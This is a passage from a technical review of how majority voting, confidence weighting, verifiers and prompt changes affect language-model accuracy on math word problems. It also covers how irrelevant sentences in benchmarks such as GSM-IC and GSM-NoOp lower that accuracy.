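More shared errors should make voting less useful, but voting helped the reasoning models at least as much as the others relative to their room for improvement. On MATH-500, going from one sample to a vote over eight added 1.1 points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the four others, but the reasoning models started closer to 100 percent. Qwen3 8B, for example, rose from 94.8 to 96.4 percent with reasoning on and from 84.4 to 89.4 percent with it off. On average, both groups gained a quarter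 of the distance between their starting score and 100 percent. On the other four tests combined, the reasoning models gained 16 percent of that distance and the others 9 percent.

Althoubi's explanation is that reasoning makes the remaining errors more alike but also leaves fewer problems on which voting is at risk of failing, and that these two effects roughly cancel. Across the ten Qwen3 comparisons, fewer than half the samples were right on an average of 13.6 percent of problems with reasoning on and 36.9 percent with it off. When fewer than half the samples were right but at least one was, voting returned the right answer 9.8 percent of the time for reasoning models and 14.4 percent for the others. That difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance, and Althoubi doesn't claim that shared errors measurably reduced the benefit of voting.

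The study used only eight samples per problem and one random seed, so voting over 40 samples could give different results. It also included no school word problems. Reasoning models make so few errors on GSM8K that the index would be hard to measure there.

### Voting on hard science questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, counted the questions on which voting lowers accuracy. The study used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, which cover difficult science rather than arithmetic. Two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question 64 times. Bahuguna then compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a majority vote over all 64.

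Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama. But average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because the losses were smaller than the gains. If the right answer is not the most probable one, its probability is below 50 percent, so voting cannot lower accuracy by as much as 50 points. If the right answer is the most probable one at 30 percent, voting can raise accuracy by up to 70 points. The largest loss on any question was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

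Bahuguna formed the predictions on 47 of the questions and confirmed them on the other 151, so the result is unlikely to be a product of searching the data. It is less surprising than it sounds, because the most common answer from a model that gets only a third of the questions right will usually be wrong, and Llama's accuracy was barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Models that solve most school arithmetic problems should lose accuracy from voting on far fewer of them.

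### High agreement on a wrong answer

Samples can agree on a wrong answer when they share an error, so a high share of the votes doesn't show that an answer is right. In the invented test of 100 problems, the right answer wins with 40 percent of the votes on the 20 problems with scattered errors, and the wrong answer wins with 60 percent on the 20 problems with a shared error. A system that accepted only answers with at least half of the votes would reject those 20 right answers and accept the 20 wrong ones.

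Real models show the same problem on hard questions. Ding found that in 77 percent of GPT-4.1's results on GPQA Diamond, at least 80 percent of the samples agreed, and that the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. Chain-of-thought prompting cut the error rate among GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers from 39 to 28 percent.

Some of this agreement seems to have come from the model often favouring options by their position rather than from the science. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Word problems with numerical answers have no options to order, so agreement may be more trustworthy there. A few GPQA questions also seem to have wrong answer keys, which makes the models look worse than they are.

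Stronger models still repeat some of their errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, varying each question by, for example, rewording it or reordering its options. They measured agreement across these versions, whereas self-consistency measures it across repeated samples of one question. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60 percent had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and in 78 percent of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

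FinQA, the dataset on company accounts, had the largest share of consistent errors, at 271 out of 327. Agreement was still informative overall, since highly consistent answers were wrong 5.8 percent of the time and the rest 34 percent of the time. Keeping only the highly consistent answers cut the error rate from 8.7 to 5.8 percent, but most of the errors were among the answers kept.

Agreement is more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stopped once the samples agreed needed 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate. Bahuguna tested a rule that drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least three quarters agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. It used 63 percent of the full vote's samples for Qwen and 71 percent for Llama, and its accuracy was within 0.2 points of the full vote's. It did not recover any of the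 questions on which voting does harm.

### Weighting the votes by confidence

If some samples are more reliable than others, giving them more weight could overturn a wrong majority. A model that is right 60 percent of the time on two-answer questions needs about 41 samples for a plain majority vote to reach 90 percent accuracy. According to *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), a vote that gave right answers twice the weight of wrong ones would need fewer than ten. The paper proposes weighting each solution by the model's own assessment of whether that solution is correct.

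None of Althoubi's 280 combinations beat a plain vote, which is strong evidence that such weights are hard to find. Bahuguna's data on the answer-token margin suggest why. The margin compares the probability the model gave its chosen option letter with that of the next most probable letter. Across all questions, 82 percent of right samples and 76 percent of wrong ones had odds above about 22,000 to 1, so the margin was somewhat informative about whether a sample was right. But the difference disappeared when Bahuguna compared right and wrong samples of the same question.

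A weighted vote has to choose between samples of the same question, but the model was typically just as confident in samples that disagreed with the majority, giving its chosen letter odds of at least 780 million to 1. Bahuguna interprets this to mean that the written solution has already fixed the answer by the time the model writes the letter. This evidence comes from one small model, and Bahuguna acknowledges that the confidence measures in the 2025 study did separate right from wrong samples within a question.

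Weighting the votes gains little elsewhere. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports 78.59 percent accuracy for a plain vote over 16 samples and 79.05 percent for a weighted one. A selector that picked the right answer whenever any sample contained it would have scored 87.19 percent, so weighting captured about a twentieth of the possible gain.

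*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) discards low-confidence solutions before the vote, in one setting keeping only the top 10 percent. Althoubi's experiments didn't test this kind of filtering, so they don't rule it out.

### Overriding the vote

Another approach keeps the majority answer unless new evidence contradicts it. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang tested this in November 2026 with three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions. A majority vote over 16 samples was right 78.4 percent of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the samples in only 43 percent of cases, so in the other 57 percent no method that chooses among the sampled answers could have helped.

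Ma and Zhang then generated eight further responses and replaced the majority answer if enough of these agreed on a different one. Ordinary solutions by the same model rarely changed the vote, as one would expect if the model keeps making the same error. Programs written by the model and run on a computer gave better results. When at least five of the eight programs had to agree, the replacements corrected 2.8 answers per 100 and spoiled 0.7. When at least six had to agree, they corrected 2.6 and spoiled none. Ma and Zhang didn't isolate the cause of the difference between programs and ordinary solutions.

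A second model may also provide evidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) takes the majority answer across several independently trained models, which depends on the models making different errors. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors, 3.5 times as many as expected if their errors were independent. In Ma and Zhang's tests, a helper model sometimes improved a weaker model's vote, but none of the combinations was clearly better than the stronger model alone.

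### Verifiers

A verifier, like the one Cobbe and colleagues trained for GSM8K in 2021, scores each solution, so in principle it can pick a right answer that only one sample reached.

By Aksu's formula, if a verifier accepts a right solution with probability β and a wrong one with probability α, the odds that an accepted solution is right are β/α times the odds before the check. On the invented problems that the model gets right 25 percent of the time, the odds before the check are 1 to 3. A verifier that accepts 80 percent of right solutions and 20 percent of wrong ones raises them to 4 to 3, so an accepted solution is right 57 percent of the time, whereas a large vote would always be wrong.

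The formula assumes that the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the verifier misreads the question in the same way as the model, it will accept the shared wrong answer about as often as the right one, and the check adds nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, warns that a weak verifier may even pick a confidently wrong answer from a larger set of candidates. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) limits its claim to stronger verifiers. Its method checks the reasoning behind each distinct answer, so a minority answer can win.

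The GSM8K results in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) show the trade-off. The paper separates problems by whether most samples were right, and the table gives the share of problems on which each method picked a right answer.

| GSM8K problems | Majority vote | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 141 with right answers in the minority | 19.3% | 38.3% |
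| 331 with right answers in the majority | 99.7% | 92.7% |
| All 472 | 75.4% | 76.5% |

The verifier chose the right answer on about 27 problems where the majority was wrong, but a wrong answer on about 23 where the majority was right, so the overall difference was only one point. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the same kind of verifier cut the selection error from 24.7 to 3.1 percent. A Countdown solution is easy to check by doing the arithmetic and comparing the result with the target, whereas checking a word problem also means judging whether the arithmetic matches the story.

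*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that reduces the work of checking by comparing solutions only where they diverge. It arranges the solutions in a tree with shared steps merged, and a trained model chooses between the branches at each fork. They tested it on four systems in which several copies of a small model work together. On GSM8K it scored about 3 to 5.5 percentage points higher than a majority vote, for example 87.4 against 83.5 percent. When the majority was wrong but at least one solution was right, AgentAuditor found the right answer 65 percent of the time. A general-purpose model that judged whole solutions did worse than the vote on GSM8K in three of the four systems.

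*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compares self-consistency with a verifier that either certifies an answer or gives none. Over three runs, 92 of the verifier's 105 certified answers were right (88 percent), compared with 29 of 35 for self-consistency (83 percent). With so few problems, chance could easily explain the gap. The verifier wrote about 45,000 tokens per problem, the length of eight or nine ordinary solutions.

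At small compute budgets, generating more samples can work better than verifying them. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) pairs a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a verifier that writes out its reasoning and checks each solution 32 times. On competition mathematics, this method needed eight times as much computation to match self-consistency, and 128 times as much to beat self-consistency's best result by 3.8 percent.

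## What happens when the question contains an irrelevant sentence?

An irrelevant sentence can weaken both defences. A model may use a number from that sentence in its chain of thought, and if enough samples do so in the same way, the majority vote selects the wrong answer. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured both effects with a test called GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context).

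### How GSM-IC works

The test starts from 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of the prompting methods in the study could solve. Sixty of them take two steps and the others take up to seven. Shi and colleagues inserted one sentence into each problem, just before the question, and filled in templates to vary that sentence in three ways:

- **Topic.** The sentence is either about the same subject as the problem or about something else, such as a person's height in a story about money.
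- **Names.** It mentions either someone connected with a character in the problem, such as that character's father, or a stranger.
- **Size of the number.** A number counts as in range if it is between a tenth of and ten times some number in the problem or its solution. Otherwise it is out of range.

In one GSM-IC problem, Steve is 5 feet 6 inches tall and grows 6 inches, and the model has to give his height in inches. The added sentence gives Mary's height as 5 feet, but the answer is still 66 + 6 = 72 inches.

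The combinations make 58,052 variants, nearly 600 for each original problem. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and left the answers unchanged. To save computation, they tested a random 4,000 variants, about 40 per problem. Their main model was code-davinci-002, the version of Codex in the earlier tables.

"Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context" reports three scores for problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Micro accuracy is the share of these variants that a method solves. Macro accuracy is the share of original problems for which it solves every variant. The normalised score divides either accuracy by the method's accuracy on the 100 original problems, so that a method doesn't look easily distracted just because it also fails without the added sentence.

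Macro accuracy is much stricter than micro accuracy. If a method solves all 40 variants of one problem and 39 of 40 variants of another, its micro accuracy is 98.75 percent and its macro accuracy is 50 percent.

### The soap problem and least-to-most prompting

Maria buys French soap at $8 a bar, and each bar lasts her two months. The question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. She needs 12 ÷ 2 = 6 bars, which cost 6 × 8 = $48. The irrelevant sentence is that every 10 months Maria's neighbour buys a new shampoo and moves to a new neighbourhood.

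Shi and colleagues gave code-davinci-002 this question with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, with a prompt asking for a Python program that an interpreter then ran, and with a least-to-most prompt. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) developed least-to-most prompting in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* for problems harder than the exemplars.

In least-to-most prompting, the model first breaks the problem into simpler questions, then answers them in order, with each answer included in the prompt for the next question. For GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues merged these two stages into one pass. In their single exemplar, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The solution first lists two questions, how many apples Anna has and how many they have together, and then answers them with 2 + 5 = 7 and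 5 + 7 = 12.

On GSM8K the method raised code-davinci-002's accuracy only slightly, from 60.9 to 62.4 percent. Accuracy rose 6 percentage points on problems with at least five steps and fell 2 on problems with two. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had failed once they wrote the list of subquestions themselves, so most of its difficulty was in choosing the subquestions.

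When the question mentioned the neighbour's shampoo, the model answered 96 with a chain of thought, 960 with least-to-most prompting and 192 with a program. The right answer is 48. The 960 has an extra factor of ten, which is the distractor's only number, so the model probably multiplied by it. The other two answers are harder to trace to the distractor, because the problem's own numbers are enough to produce them (12 × 8 = 96 and 2 × 12 × 8 = 192). A distractor can apparently disturb a calculation without contributing a number to it.

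*System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) shows a GSM-IC problem that Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat got wrong after using an irrelevant sentence. Megan has 5 pieces of candy, and Mary has 3 times as many and then gets 10 more, so Mary has 25. In the irrelevant sentence, Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. The model treated the books as candy, set Max's candy equal to Mary's in an equation, made two mistakes in solving it and concluded that Mary has 328 pieces.

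### Accuracy with and without a vote

The next table gives code-davinci-002's accuracy in percent on the 100 clean problems and on the 4,000 variants with a distractor. The chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts each contained one exemplar without a distractor. The "instruction only" prompt had no exemplar, only "Let's think step by step". For the votes, Shi and colleagues drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.7.

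| Prompt | Method | Clean problems | With distractor (micro) | Loss in points | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | One solution | 95 | 72.4 | 22.6 | 76.2 |
| Chain of thought | Vote | 96 | 88.1 | 7.9 | 91.8 |
| Least-to-most | One solution | 94 | 77.5 | 16.5 | 82.4 |
| Least-to-most | Vote | 99 | 93.4 | 5.6 | 94.3 |
| Instruction only | One solution | 44 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 65.9 |
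| Instruction only | Vote | 76 | 64.3 | 11.7 | 84.6 |

Adding a single irrelevant sentence lowered the chain-of-thought prompt's score by more than a fifth on problems it had previously almost all solved. The score for program writing fell even more, from 83 to 54.4 percent, since an interpreter will run a program even if it uses an irrelevant number.

Least-to-most prompting was more accurate than chain-of-thought prompting on problems with an irrelevant sentence, and almost all of its advantage came from the longer problems. On two-step problems, least-to-most prompting scored 74.9 percent and chain-of-thought prompting 73.5 percent. On longer problems, they scored 81.5 and 70.8 percent. Listing the subquestions first may help the model leave out facts it doesn't need to answer them, although the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

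Macro accuracy is far lower. With one solution per question, the chain-of-thought prompt solved every tested variant of only 6 of the 100 problems, and least-to-most prompting did so for 18. Voting raised these figures to 30 and 45. Even the best combination got at least one variant wrong for more than half the problems, though all 100 were solvable in their original form.

These numbers make the failures look worse than they are. With a chain of thought and a vote, the model got about 476 of the 4,000 variants wrong. The errors were spread over 70 problems, with an average of about 7 wrong out of 40 variants for each. The failures cluster in certain problems. If each variant had an independent 88.1 percent chance of success, the model would solve all 40 variants of a problem less than 1 percent of the time, but it did so for 30 percent of the problems. Evidently, the model can solve some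 problems with almost any added sentence but fails on others when particular sentences are added.

### Protection or general improvement?

Voting makes models more accurate on clean problems too, so a higher score on GSM-IC doesn't by itself show that voting protects against distractors. One way to separate the two effects is to compare how much accuracy models lose, with and without voting, when a distractor is added.

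With the chain-of-thought prompt, voting cut the accuracy lost to the irrelevant sentence from 22.6 points to 7.9. It added 15.7 points on distracted problems and only 1 on clean ones, so nearly all of the gain looks like protection against the distraction. With the instruction-only prompt, voting added 35.3 points on distracted problems, the largest gain in the table, but it also added 32 on clean ones. The loss shrank by only 3.3 points, from 15.0 to 11.7, so most of that gain was a general improvement in accuracy.

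The instruction-only prompt, however, solved just 44 clean problems, so it had few points to lose. Its normalised scores show that it lost 34 percent of its accuracy without a vote and 15 percent with one, so voting more than halved the relative loss, as it did for the other two prompts. The loss in points measures how many more wrong answers a user would see because of distractors, while the normalised score measures the share of its accuracy that a method keeps when distractors are added.

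The way Shi and colleagues chose the problems also affects the comparison. They kept only problems that at least one method solved, so the chain-of-thought prompt already scored 95 percent without distractors and voting could add at most 5 points. On all of GSM8K, where the same model made many more mistakes, voting added 17.9 points without distractors, which is more than the 15.7 it added on the distracted problems. This suggests that the added sentence turns easy problems into moderately hard ones, and that voting helps with those about as much as with any others. The clean scores also come from only 100 questions, so each point is one problem.

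### A right answer in nearly every set of 20

Shi and colleagues report that, for both chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting, at least one of the 20 samples had the right answer on 99.7 percent of the problems with an irrelevant sentence, or all but about 12 of the 4,000. The vote over chain-of-thought samples was wrong on about 476 problems, so in roughly 97 percent of its failures the right answer was among the samples but was outvoted. Always picking a right answer when there was one would have raised the chain-of-thought score from 88.1 to 99.7 percent.

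The figure shows that a distractor seldom stops the model from producing the right answer at least once in 20 samples, but it is a weak measure of reliability. If a model is right only a quarter of the time on a problem, the chance that at least one of 20 independent samples is right is 1 − 0.75²⁰, which is also 99.7 percent. A model could therefore reach this score while being wrong three times out of four. Some of the matches may also be luck, since the answers are whole numbers and only the final number is checked.

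A perfect selector would need to know the answer. Choosing the most common answer fails whenever the distractor leads more samples to one wrong number than to the right one. Other signals are hard to rely on. Althoubi found that, in the same network, a higher probability on the model's answer could predict that the answer was right with reasoning switched off and wrong with reasoning switched on. A trained combination of six signals brought no gain on subjects outside its training data.

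The number of right answers available also depends on how hard the problems are. In Ma and Zhang's tests on competition mathematics, a right answer appeared among 16 samples in 87.7 percent of cases, but choosing better among the samples could have corrected fewer than half of the wrong votes. On GSM-IC, better selection could in theory have corrected nearly all the wrong votes, partly because the test contains only problems that some method had already solved.

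### Which distractors do the most damage

All three features of the added sentence affected accuracy. The table gives the chain-of-thought prompt's micro accuracy in percent, with one solution per question.

| Feature of the distractor | More confusing version | Less confusing version |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Same as the problem: 63.1 | Different: 80.7 |
| Names | Connected with a character: 68.3 | Unconnected: 76.6 |
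| Number | In range: 70.2 | Out of range: 74.6 |

Topic made the largest difference, at 17.6 points, and the size of the number made the smallest. A sentence about a neighbour's shampoo fits a story about soap, so the model has to understand what the question asks for to recognise that the sentence is irrelevant. Weston and Sukhbaatar also found that sentences on the same topic lowered LLaMA-2-70B-chat's accuracy more than random ones did.

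Even the less confusing versions caused errors. The score with off-topic sentences was 80.7 percent, about 14 points below the clean score of 95 percent. The 1,000 books in the candy problem are also out of range, at 40 times the largest number in the problem or its solution, but they still misled LLaMA.

### An instruction or a better exemplar

Voting over 20 samples takes a lot of compute, and Shi and colleagues also tried two remedies that add almost none. The first is an instruction in the prompt telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information. The second is a distractor in the exemplar. They added that Liz has 4 peaches to the problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples and left the solution as it was, so the exemplar showed a solution that doesn't use one of the numbers.

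The table gives micro accuracy and, in brackets, macro accuracy for code-davinci-002 on the distracted problems, with one solution per question.

| Prompt | Unchanged | With instruction | With distractor in exemplar | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 72.4 (6) | 77.8 (15) | 76.8 (14) | 78.1 (17) |
| Least-to-most | 77.5 (18) | 80.6 (25) | 80.7 (28) | 82.8 (28) |
| Program | 54.4 (5) | 56.7 (6) | 62.2 (9) | 63.2 (12) |

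Each remedy recovered about 5 of the 22.6 points that the chain-of-thought prompt had lost. Using both recovered little more than using one, so they probably correct mostly the same errors. Voting recovered about three times as much as either remedy alone. When added to "Let's think step by step" without an exemplar, the instruction raised accuracy only from 29.0 to 30.5 percent.

Including irrelevant information in an exemplar makes sense as a remedy because exemplars without it set a pattern of using every number in the question. Shi and colleagues found that four exemplars did better than one on problems without distractors, but not on problems of more than two steps that contained a distractor. Several exemplars without distractors may teach the solution format better but also strengthen the habit of using every number.

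Later evidence on exemplars with distractors is mixed. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) added irrelevant numbers to exemplars while keeping their solutions correct, and tested three sizes of Llama 2 on word problems from another dataset, PROBLEMATHIC. On the dataset's complex problems, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 50.5 percent when no exemplar contained an irrelevant number to 28.2 percent when all of them did, while the accuracy of the two larger models hardly changed. On the simple problems, the smallest and largest models both lost accuracy. A weak model may copy the irrelevant material in an exemplar without learning to ignore it.

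### Naming or deleting the distractor

An instruction to ignore irrelevant information leaves the model to work out which information that is. Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024), in *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions*, made the prompt more specific. Their method has three steps:

1. A program splits the problem into statements with at most one number each. A small language model turns each statement into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program marks statements whose vectors differ most from those of the question or the other statements.
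2. The large model gets a separate question about each marked statement, asking whether it is relevant to solving the problem.
3. Those verdicts go into the prompt, with an instruction to take them into account and ignore the irrelevant statements.

The first step is not reliable enough to use alone. In the problem about Steve's height, it marks Mary's height, but it also marks the 6 inches that Steve grows, which the solution needs. The second step is meant to recover such statements.

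Wu and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on 1,000 GSM-IC variants with two-step solutions and 1,000 with longer ones. Each cell shows percent accuracy on the two-step problems, then on the longer ones. None of the prompts include exemplars.

| Prompt | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 70.7 / 62.5 | 87.0 / 82.0 |
| General instruction to ignore irrelevant conditions | 82.4 / 64.3 | 89.2 / 84.4 |
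| "Let's think step by step" with verdicts on each marked statement | 84.7 / 71.4 | 92.7 / 88.6 |

The general instruction raised text-davinci-003's score by almost 12 points on two-step problems but by less than 2 on longer ones. Naming the suspect statements helped on both kinds of problem. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, the general instruction raised the score by only about 2 points. Weston and Sukhbaatar found no consistent improvement from a similar instruction on LLaMA-2-70B-chat, so its effect depends on the model.

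Part of the gain from naming irrelevant statements is general. Wu and colleagues also ran their method on SingleEq, an older set of word problems. They state in their analysis that its problems contain no irrelevant conditions, but their description of the datasets suggests that some do. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 7.5 points on SingleEq, more than the 5.7 and 6.6 it gained on GSM-IC, so thinking about each statement may have helped that model as much as identifying the distractors did. The older text-davinci-003 gained 4.2 points on SingleEq and 14.0 and 8.9 on GSM-IC, which looks much more like protection against distractors.

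The method is also faster than voting. When Wu and colleagues used exemplars with complex solutions, it was nearly as accurate as a vote over ten samples and took a quarter to half as long per problem.

Another option is to delete the distractor before the model solves the problem. Weston and Sukhbaatar asked LLaMA-2-70B-chat to rewrite the question, keeping only the related and useful parts, and then to solve the rewritten version without seeing the original. Accuracy rose from 51.7 to 61.3 percent on problems with on-topic distractors, and by about 12 points on problems with random ones. In the candy problem, the rewritten question left out Max and his books, and the model correctly answered 25.

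Deleting sentences the model judges irrelevant fails if it removes something it needs. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, Wu and colleagues found that deletion gave 89.2 percent accuracy on two-step problems and 84.8 percent on longer ones, about 4 points below their own method, which leaves the sentences in and tells the model to ignore them. They attribute the difference mainly to useful statements that the model had wrongly judged irrelevant. Weston and Sukhbaatar found the reverse on factual questions that came with a user's mistaken opinion. Accuracy fell from 80.3 to 74.5 percent when the original text stayed in the prompt next to the cleaned version. The two results may differ because an opinion is easy to remove without losing any facts, whereas a single missing number makes a word problem unsolvable.

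### How far the results carry

GSM-IC measures distraction on easy problems. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 87.0 and 82.0 percent on Wu and colleagues' two sets of problems with an irrelevant sentence added, but 78.6 percent on GSM8K as a whole with the same prompt. Even with the added sentence, the selected problems were no harder for the model than an average GSM8K problem. The results don't show how a distractor affects accuracy on problems that are already difficult.

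The added sentences are also artificial. Every variant contains exactly one distractor, in the same place and built from a limited set of templates. People who include unnecessary details in a question scatter them through the story, and may include several. The scores could be too high or too low, because a sentence about a stranger's height is easy to spot, while a bizarre one about a neighbour who moves house every ten months may confuse a model more than ordinary clutter would. *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (2025) uses language models instead of templates to write and refine the distractors.

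Shi and colleagues tested only two OpenAI models, both from 2022. The accuracy of the second, text-davinci-003, fell from 80 to 68.4 percent with chain-of-thought prompting and from 81 to 76.3 percent with least-to-most prompting. The loss differed considerably between the two models. Newer models lose less from a single irrelevant sentence. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), a multilingual test, Gemini 3.0 Pro lost 1.8 points on average.

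## Do later tests and newer models show the same weakness to distractors?

Distractors still cause errors in newer models, and some have lost far more accuracy than Gemini 3.0 Pro did. On GSM-NoOp, a 2024 test, GPT-4o lost 32 points of accuracy, and o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, lost 15. Researchers have since disputed whether the test's questions are fair.

### GSM-Symbolic and GSM-NoOp

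In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that do well on GSM8K can reason or have partly memorised its questions. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables, and set conditions on the values, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They generated 50 versions of each problem, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models with eight chain-of-thought examples in each prompt.

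Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the 100 originals. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers did. Scores may have dropped because some GSM8K questions were in the models' training data, which made the originals too easy.

GSM-NoOp (short for "no operation") adds to these templates a clause that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

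GSM-IC's distractors usually concern another person or another subject, like the neighbour's shampoo. The kiwi clause describes the things being counted and suggests an operation to perform on them. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models, all with chains of thought.

| Model | 100 original problems | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Points lost to the added clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
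| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

The stronger models lost less accuracy, but even o1-preview gave three times as many wrong answers with the clause as without it. In one problem it got wrong, a shopper buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question mentions that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The right total is $291, but the model took 10 percent off every price and answered $261.90.

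Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried to restore accuracy with better exemplars. In one version, all eight exemplars were variants of the test question with different names and numbers and without the extra clause. The models could copy the right steps, yet the scores of models such as Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 stayed within the normal variation. Some weaker models improved a lot. This version is a fairly indirect test, because the exemplars show how to solve the problem but not what to do with the extra clause.

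In the other version, the eight exemplars came from different GSM-NoOp questions, and each solution ignored its irrelevant clause. Llama 3 8B's score did not change and Phi-3's fell slightly. On GSM-IC, adding a distractor to the exemplar had recovered about 5 of the 22.6 points lost. Showing a model how to ignore a distractor seems to work less well when the distractor suggests a calculation.

### Could the drops be chance?

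Each model's score on the original problems comes from only 100 questions. A model that solves 80 percent of such questions in the long run will typically score between 72 and 88 on a set of 100. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this objection in a 2025 blog post, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They found no statistically significant difference between the originals and GSM-Symbolic for 21 of the 25 models. Three models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did better. Taken together, the results were weak evidence of a decline.

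Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the templates tend to use larger numbers than the original problems. In the one template that the paper prints in full, the original problem has 62 toys, but the new versions have between 100 and 500. From a separate test of addition, they estimated that this change alone would lower the score of the small model Phi-3.5-mini by 4.5 points on that template. Its score actually fell by 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated drop was less than one point.

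Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a method that allows for the 50 versions of each problem being related. Only eight models changed significantly, and four of those changes were no longer significant once the analysis allowed for the size of the numbers. When the models wrote programs for a computer to run, larger numbers no longer predicted wrong answers, as one would expect if the trouble was calculation.

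Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their GSM-Symbolic results are not significant under these statistical assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a solver that understands a school problem should get it right every time, whatever names it contains, so its answers should not be treated as weighted coin tosses. Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed renamed versions of problems it had solved. They checked the equations in that model's solutions and found that 98.9 percent were correct on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on GSM-Symbolic. Over a four-step problem, that difference would lower accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, but the model's accuracy fell by 8.

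Their reply gives a reasonable definition of perfect reasoning, but it does not show that the models did worse on the new versions than on the old ones, which was the claim in dispute.

None of this explains the losses on GSM-NoOp, which are far too large for chance. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on it than on the original questions. To avoid counting near-copies, they also picked seven models from different families, and all seven lost accuracy. If the added clauses made no difference, all seven would lose accuracy about once in 128 tries. Długosz and colleagues did not test GSM-NoOp.

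### Are the clauses really irrelevant?

A more serious objection to GSM-NoOp is that a sensible reader might use the added clause. People rarely mention a detail for no reason, so a model that subtracts the small kiwis may be inferring what the questioner meant.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this idea on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of Mirzadeh's team worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses in the same style for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. Across the full set, adding these clauses lowered the models' accuracy by almost as much as in the original study.

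OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 of the 945 passed. For example, it passed a clause about four of the boys in a problem being siblings of some of the girls, but failed one about an item being on sale at another price last month, which could leave a reader unsure which price to use. On the 117 questions, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same test more leniently and kept 36 percent of the clauses, and the models again showed no detectable loss.

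The result is strong evidence that ambiguity caused much of the drop on the new questions, but weaker evidence that models can ignore any irrelevant clause. The filter used a language model to judge whether a reasonable solver might use the clause, which is close to judging whether the clause would mislead a language model. It therefore probably removed some fair but difficult distractors along with the unfair ones. With only 117 questions, the test could also miss a real loss of a few points.

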